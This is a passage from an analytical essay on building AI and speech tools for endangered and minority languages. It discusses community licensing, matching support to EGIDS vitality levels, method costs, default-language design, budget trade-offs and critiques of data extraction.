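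*The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise for isiXhosa, a South African language. Researchers and African companies may use the recordings for free, while other companies pay a fee that goes towards recording more speech. The researchers project that this could turn 10 hours of speech into 893 within a year. That seems far too optimistic. They assume a monthly income of 1% of the original cost, growing by 20% a quarter, which comes to about 16% over the year. At the original price, that pays for less than two more hours. The licence may be fair, but its fees alone won't pay for much more recording.

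The lack of a suitable licence also does harm. Rajab and colleagues mention a collection of more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a Namibian dialect, that its makers never released because no licence would have benefited the people who created it. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026) points out that agreeing such terms takes time and trust, which slows any attempt to cover many languages. The delay does harm, but much less than a release that a community regrets and can't undo.

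### Matching support to the language's situation

EGIDS describes how a community uses its language but not what speakers can do in it on a phone, and the two often differ. Pava, Mullaney and colleagues, in *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?*, sort languages by digital support. Hokkien has tens of millions of speakers but only a few tools, while Irish is endangered but has many because the Irish state paid for them. Pava and colleagues find no sign of digital support for 3,996 languages, and only some content or a way to encode text for another 3,304. These two groups make up 93% of the total.

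For most of these languages, people need a keyboard with all the letters and a font that displays them before they need an assistant. Some communities may choose not to write their language, and Pava and colleagues report that researchers are developing tools for languages that people only speak.

| EGIDS level | How people use the language | What to build first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Schools and often media use it | Functional parity and an active offer in public services |
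| 5 and 6a | Everyone speaks it, few write it | Speech tools for messages, questions and services |
| 6b and 7 | Some or all parents have stopped passing it on | Help for parents and learners |
| 8a to 9 | Grandparents speak it, or nobody does | Recordings, transcripts and lessons made from them |

At levels 0 to 4, people can already read the language and expect to use it in public, so a poor assistant gives them a reason to switch to another language. Support should come first in clinics, tax offices and school platforms, because people can't easily avoid using them.

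At levels 5 and 6a, a chatbot that requires typing pushes people towards the dominant language, since that is the one they learned to write. Speech recognition suits them better because it lets them dictate a message or ask about a crop disease aloud. A language like Neko, which every child in its village still learns, may need no urgent support. The priority there is to avoid disrupting it, for instance with a free voice assistant that works only in Tok Pisin, Papua New Guinea's common language.

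Levels 6b and 7 are the hardest to support because talk between adults and children in the language has broken down, and software can't replace the adult. It can help a mother who understands Hakka but is embarrassed to speak it, for example by letting her hear a neighbour's bath-time phrases or practise pronunciation in private. Te Hiku has built an app called Rongo for practising Māori pronunciation, which, according to the ITU, aims to restore the native sound of the language. Recordings of real people are safer than generated speech here, and a generated voice should first pass the strict test for learners' tools described earlier.

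Signed languages need the same care. Catherine Greenwood, who chairs New Zealand's sign language board, said people learning to sign from AI should ask whether Deaf people had been involved and whether the signs were right (Dalton-Reedy, 2026, *Tāngata Turi raise alarms over AI risks to New Zealand Sign Language*).

Where few speakers remain, recording is more urgent than transcription. Elders' time is the scarcest resource, and they may prefer to spend it teaching. Speech recognition can reduce the transcription work. The University of Auckland's *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test* (2024) describes a trial of Te Hiku's transcription tool at an archive of Māori and Pacific recordings. An online archive also reaches people who have moved away. When Te Hiku described its own archive, 84% of the five tribes' members lived outside the far north.

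One language can need several of these kinds of support in different places. Hakka might be at level 7 in a Taiwanese city and 6b in a mountain township, so the choice of support should depend on its level in each place rather than the level listed in a catalogue.

### Methods and what they cost

A community with little money should try the cheapest method first and stop when the result is good enough. For speech, that means testing existing software. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a speech recognition system from Meta that covers more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that had never had speech recognition. If a language is not among them, a speaker can supply a handful of recordings with transcripts and get a usable result without training a model, though the researchers acknowledge that this is less accurate than a fully trained system.

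Meta published the models, including small ones for low-power devices, so a community can run one on its own computer and adapt it without sharing its recordings. Keegan and Eng took a similar approach to their synthetic voice, using open software that works offline and only 7 hours and 45 minutes of recordings, where developers usually recommend hundreds of hours. The voice's word error rate was 6.78%. When 68 fluent speakers tried to tell it from Katipa's own voice, they were right 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

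If the available software isn't good enough, the next step is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on the language. *How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) fine-tuned three speech models for six languages. Training on 200 hours of speech in one language took an average of 6 to 26 hours, depending on the model. If renting a machine cost $3 an hour, that training would cost $18 to $78.

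Paying people costs far more than computing. If transcribing one hour of speech takes eight hours of work at $20 an hour, 200 hours of transcripts cost $32,000, at least 400 times as much as the computing. Transcribing ten hours, the average per language in the new recordings Meta published, would cost $1,600. A budget that goes mostly to computing therefore probably leaves out pay for the speakers.

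For text, a developer can add a language to an open model with an adapter, a small file of extra parameters. In *COMPASS* (2026), training one took between 45 minutes and two and a quarter hours, and the file was 40 megabytes. The method also uses training examples from other languages. But *Modular Monolingual Adaptation using Pretrained Language Models* (2026) found that models adapted to Quechua still performed poorly, mainly because there was so little training text. Using examples from other languages could also distort the added language. Moorkens and Jannet (2026), in *Translation and data ethics*, cite research showing that the grammar of larger languages affects what models write in smaller ones. A Hakka assistant built mostly on Mandarin might produce Mandarin sentences with Hakka words in them.

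The most ambitious choice is to build a new model. Kumaresan, G and Kezendirane (2026) did this for Tamil in *Agaram 2.5B*, spending about $13,900 on computing and paid services for two models. That figure excludes the work of the three developers, which took nearly a year. The final model runs on an ordinary computer and translates between Tamil and English better, in both directions, than a larger open model from Google. It needs about a sixth as many tokens for Tamil text as a widely used tokeniser produces. However, it is weak on facts and does not reliably refuse harmful requests.

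Tamil has tens of millions of speakers and a lot of text. The final model's training included roughly 19 billion words of Tamil, counting repeats. The Greenlandic newspaper's translator was built from 23,000 articles, or about 9 million words if they averaged 400 words each, which is about 1/2,000 as many. Building a model from scratch is therefore an option for national and large regional languages, hardly any of which are endangered.

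| Method | What it needs from speakers | Computing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing speech system, no training | A handful of recordings with transcripts | An ordinary or rented computer | Less accurate |
| Fine-tuned speech model | Hours to hundreds of hours of transcripts | 6 to 26 hours of training | Transcription is expensive |
| Adapter on an open language model | Thousands of examples | 45 minutes to 2¼ hours of training | Weak where there is little text |
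| New language model | Billions of words | Part of about $13,900 for two models | Weak on facts, and takes most of a year |

Public programmes cost far more than any of these because they pay staff for years. New Zealand's government awarded Te Hiku NZ$13 million for Papa Reo, its language technology project, according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*. The money covers seven years and several tools, and the plan included New Zealand English and Pacific languages as well as Māori. Most of it pays for skilled people who know the language, and the cheaper methods depend on such people too.

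### Default languages and real use

A tool helps a language only if people use it in that language. Many young Welsh speakers would accept a service in Welsh but would not ask for one, so an assistant should greet people in both languages. It should then remember which one they choose and keep to it after an update. It should not guess someone's language from a surname or an address, because some Hakka people don't speak Hakka and would feel shut out.

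It also has to accept the language as people type it. When Kumaresan and colleagues opened a test version of their Tamil chatbot to the public, an AI classed 45% of the messages from the first two days as Tamil in Latin letters, often mixed with English, 37% as English and only 13% as Tamil in its own script. A chatbot that accepted only Tamil script would have rejected most of the Tamil messages.

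How an assistant responds when it fails to understand is also a default. Soon after chatbots became popular, AlgorithmWatch's *ChatGPT-like models boom, but small languages remain in shadows* reported that Amazon's Alexa sometimes answered a question in Basque by saying it might not have understood, then offering to teach the user a French greeting. An assistant that has misheard a Hakka sentence should ask again in Hakka before it suggests Mandarin.

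To find out whether the support works, a council should track what users do rather than count features. Suppose 1,000 Hakka speakers open an assistant in a month. 300 start in Hakka, 120 are still using it at the end, 90 of those finish what they came to do, and 40 of those 90 use Hakka again the next month. In this example, 700 speakers never begin in Hakka, so the greeting needs attention first. Another 180 begin in Hakka and then stop using it, which points to poor quality.

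In a small community, such records can identify people. A neighbour may recognise the writer from one message in a rare dialect about an illness. The company should therefore count sessions without keeping what people said, withhold any figure that covers only a few people, and let the body that authorised the project see the totals and stop the counting if it chooses. People may use Hakka more with the assistant without speaking it more at home, so the council would still need to ask parents what they speak to their children.

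### Dividing a budget

Suppose a foundation has $200,000 and must choose between two languages. One has a million speakers and is at level 4, so all parents pass it on. The other has 20,000 speakers and is at level 6b. The foundation wants to bring back as much as possible of the AI use that people have moved to the dominant language, and estimates it like this:

added hours of use = speakers × share using AI × share of that use that would return × hours a year

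It assumes that 40% of speakers use AI, that each of them uses it for 50 hours a year, and that better support would return 5% of that use to the minority language. All three figures are invented.

| | Larger language | Smaller language |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Added hours a year | 1,000,000 × 0.4 × 0.05 × 50 = 1,000,000 | 20,000 × 0.4 × 0.05 × 50 = 20,000 |
| Cost of the project | $200,000 | $100,000 |
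| Added hours a year per dollar | 5 | 0.2 |

The foundation would give everything to the larger language. The gain per speaker is the same in both, one hour a year, so the rule ranks the languages only by size and cost. Better software for the smaller language could not change the result. If all of its speakers' AI use returned to the language, they would gain 20 hours each, or 400,000 in total, less than half the larger language's gain from getting back 5%. A rule based on hours will nearly always favour the languages least at risk, because languages with many speakers tend to be safer.

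Now suppose the foundation counts children instead. Families who speak the smaller language have 400 babies a year, and 60% of the parents pass it on. If support raised that to 61%, four more children a year would grow up speaking it. In the larger language all parents already pass it on, so support can't increase the number. Nobody has shown that AI support raises transmission at all, but counting children at least measures what the foundation is worried about.

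The foundation could reserve half the money for languages that some parents have stopped passing on, and use the hours rule for the other half. If half the money brought the larger language half the gain, the reserve would reduce that language's gain by 500,000 hours and give the smaller one 20,000. The foundation should openly state that it would be accepting this loss to help an uncertain number of children.

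The smaller community might also prefer to spend its $100,000 on something other than AI. For example, it could pay a playgroup leader $25,000 a year for four years. If AI support did add four speakers a year, it would add 16 in that time, so the playgroup would be the better choice if more than 16 children learned to speak the language because of it.

The formula also leaves out people who cannot use AI at all, because it counts only those who would return from the dominant language. A farmer who speaks only the minority language would gain the full 50 hours, so the foundation should count people like him separately.

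### Is technology the wrong remedy?

Some linguists doubt that communities should want this technology. The computational linguist Amandalynne Paullada, quoted by Moorkens and Jannet, wrote in 2020 that Western writing on endangered languages "uncritically" treats building technology for them as "a social good". Steven Bird, who works on language technology with Aboriginal communities in Australia, has warned of extraction, which Keren and colleagues summarise as outside institutions taking language data and returning nothing meaningful to speakers. The Māori technologist Amber Craig told Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*, that people keep giving data to entities that "don’t care about us".

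Keren and colleagues reply that leaving languages out is also a decision, and that it harms people who can't dictate a message or search their own oral archives. They add that the lack of tools speeds up language shift, as younger speakers turn to languages that have them. This second claim goes beyond the evidence, because Kornai, whom they cite, studied whether languages would come into use online, not what parents speak to their children. Their point about exclusion is much stronger, but it doesn't entitle a company to override a community's refusal.

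Better terms for communities can partly answer the charge that AI projects are extractive. *Data colonialism and indigenous languages in AI* (2026), a review of projects for Irish, Māori, Guarani and Inuktitut, finds some practices that repeat colonial patterns and others that strengthen the communities. Te Hiku shows that a community can build the technology for its own purposes, but few communities have the resources Te Hiku had, which included an archive dating back to 1990, a trusted organisation and millions in public money.

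Another objection is that technology takes money from schools and rights. In New Zealand it doesn't appear to have taken much. Papa Reo's award is about NZ$1.9 million a year, while the government's 2026 budget set aside NZ$48 million over four years for Māori broadcasting, or NZ$12 million a year (Paewai, 2026, *$48m boost for Māori broadcasting*). Some of the money for technology would never have gone to a school. Google gave the Waikato team a grant with no conditions, and Keegan used part of it to pay Katipa properly.

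Speakers' time is a more serious worry than money. Te Hiku relies on two or three language specialists to check each model. In a community with five fluent elders, correcting transcripts takes time they could spend with children, and a grant can't increase the number of fluent elders. Before starting a project, a planner should ask the elders what they would otherwise do with that time.

Roche is right that AI can't make up for schools and rights that a state withholds, and this applies to more than the harshest cases. Moorkens and Jannet similarly argue that Europe's small languages need favourable economic, educational and legal conditions as well as tools. So support for AI makes most sense where those conditions already exist, as in Wales or the Basque Country, or where a community has chosen it as part of a wider plan.

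Elsewhere the danger is that officials treat a cheap tool as a reason to stop paying interpreters, teachers and broadcasters. Greenwood warns that mistakes in AI signing could do great harm in hospitals and courts, and Deaf advocates in New Zealand want to protect interpreters' jobs. When a community authorises a project, it can require the health service or council using the tool to keep its interpreters, teachers and broadcasting hours at their present level, and withdraw permission if they fall.
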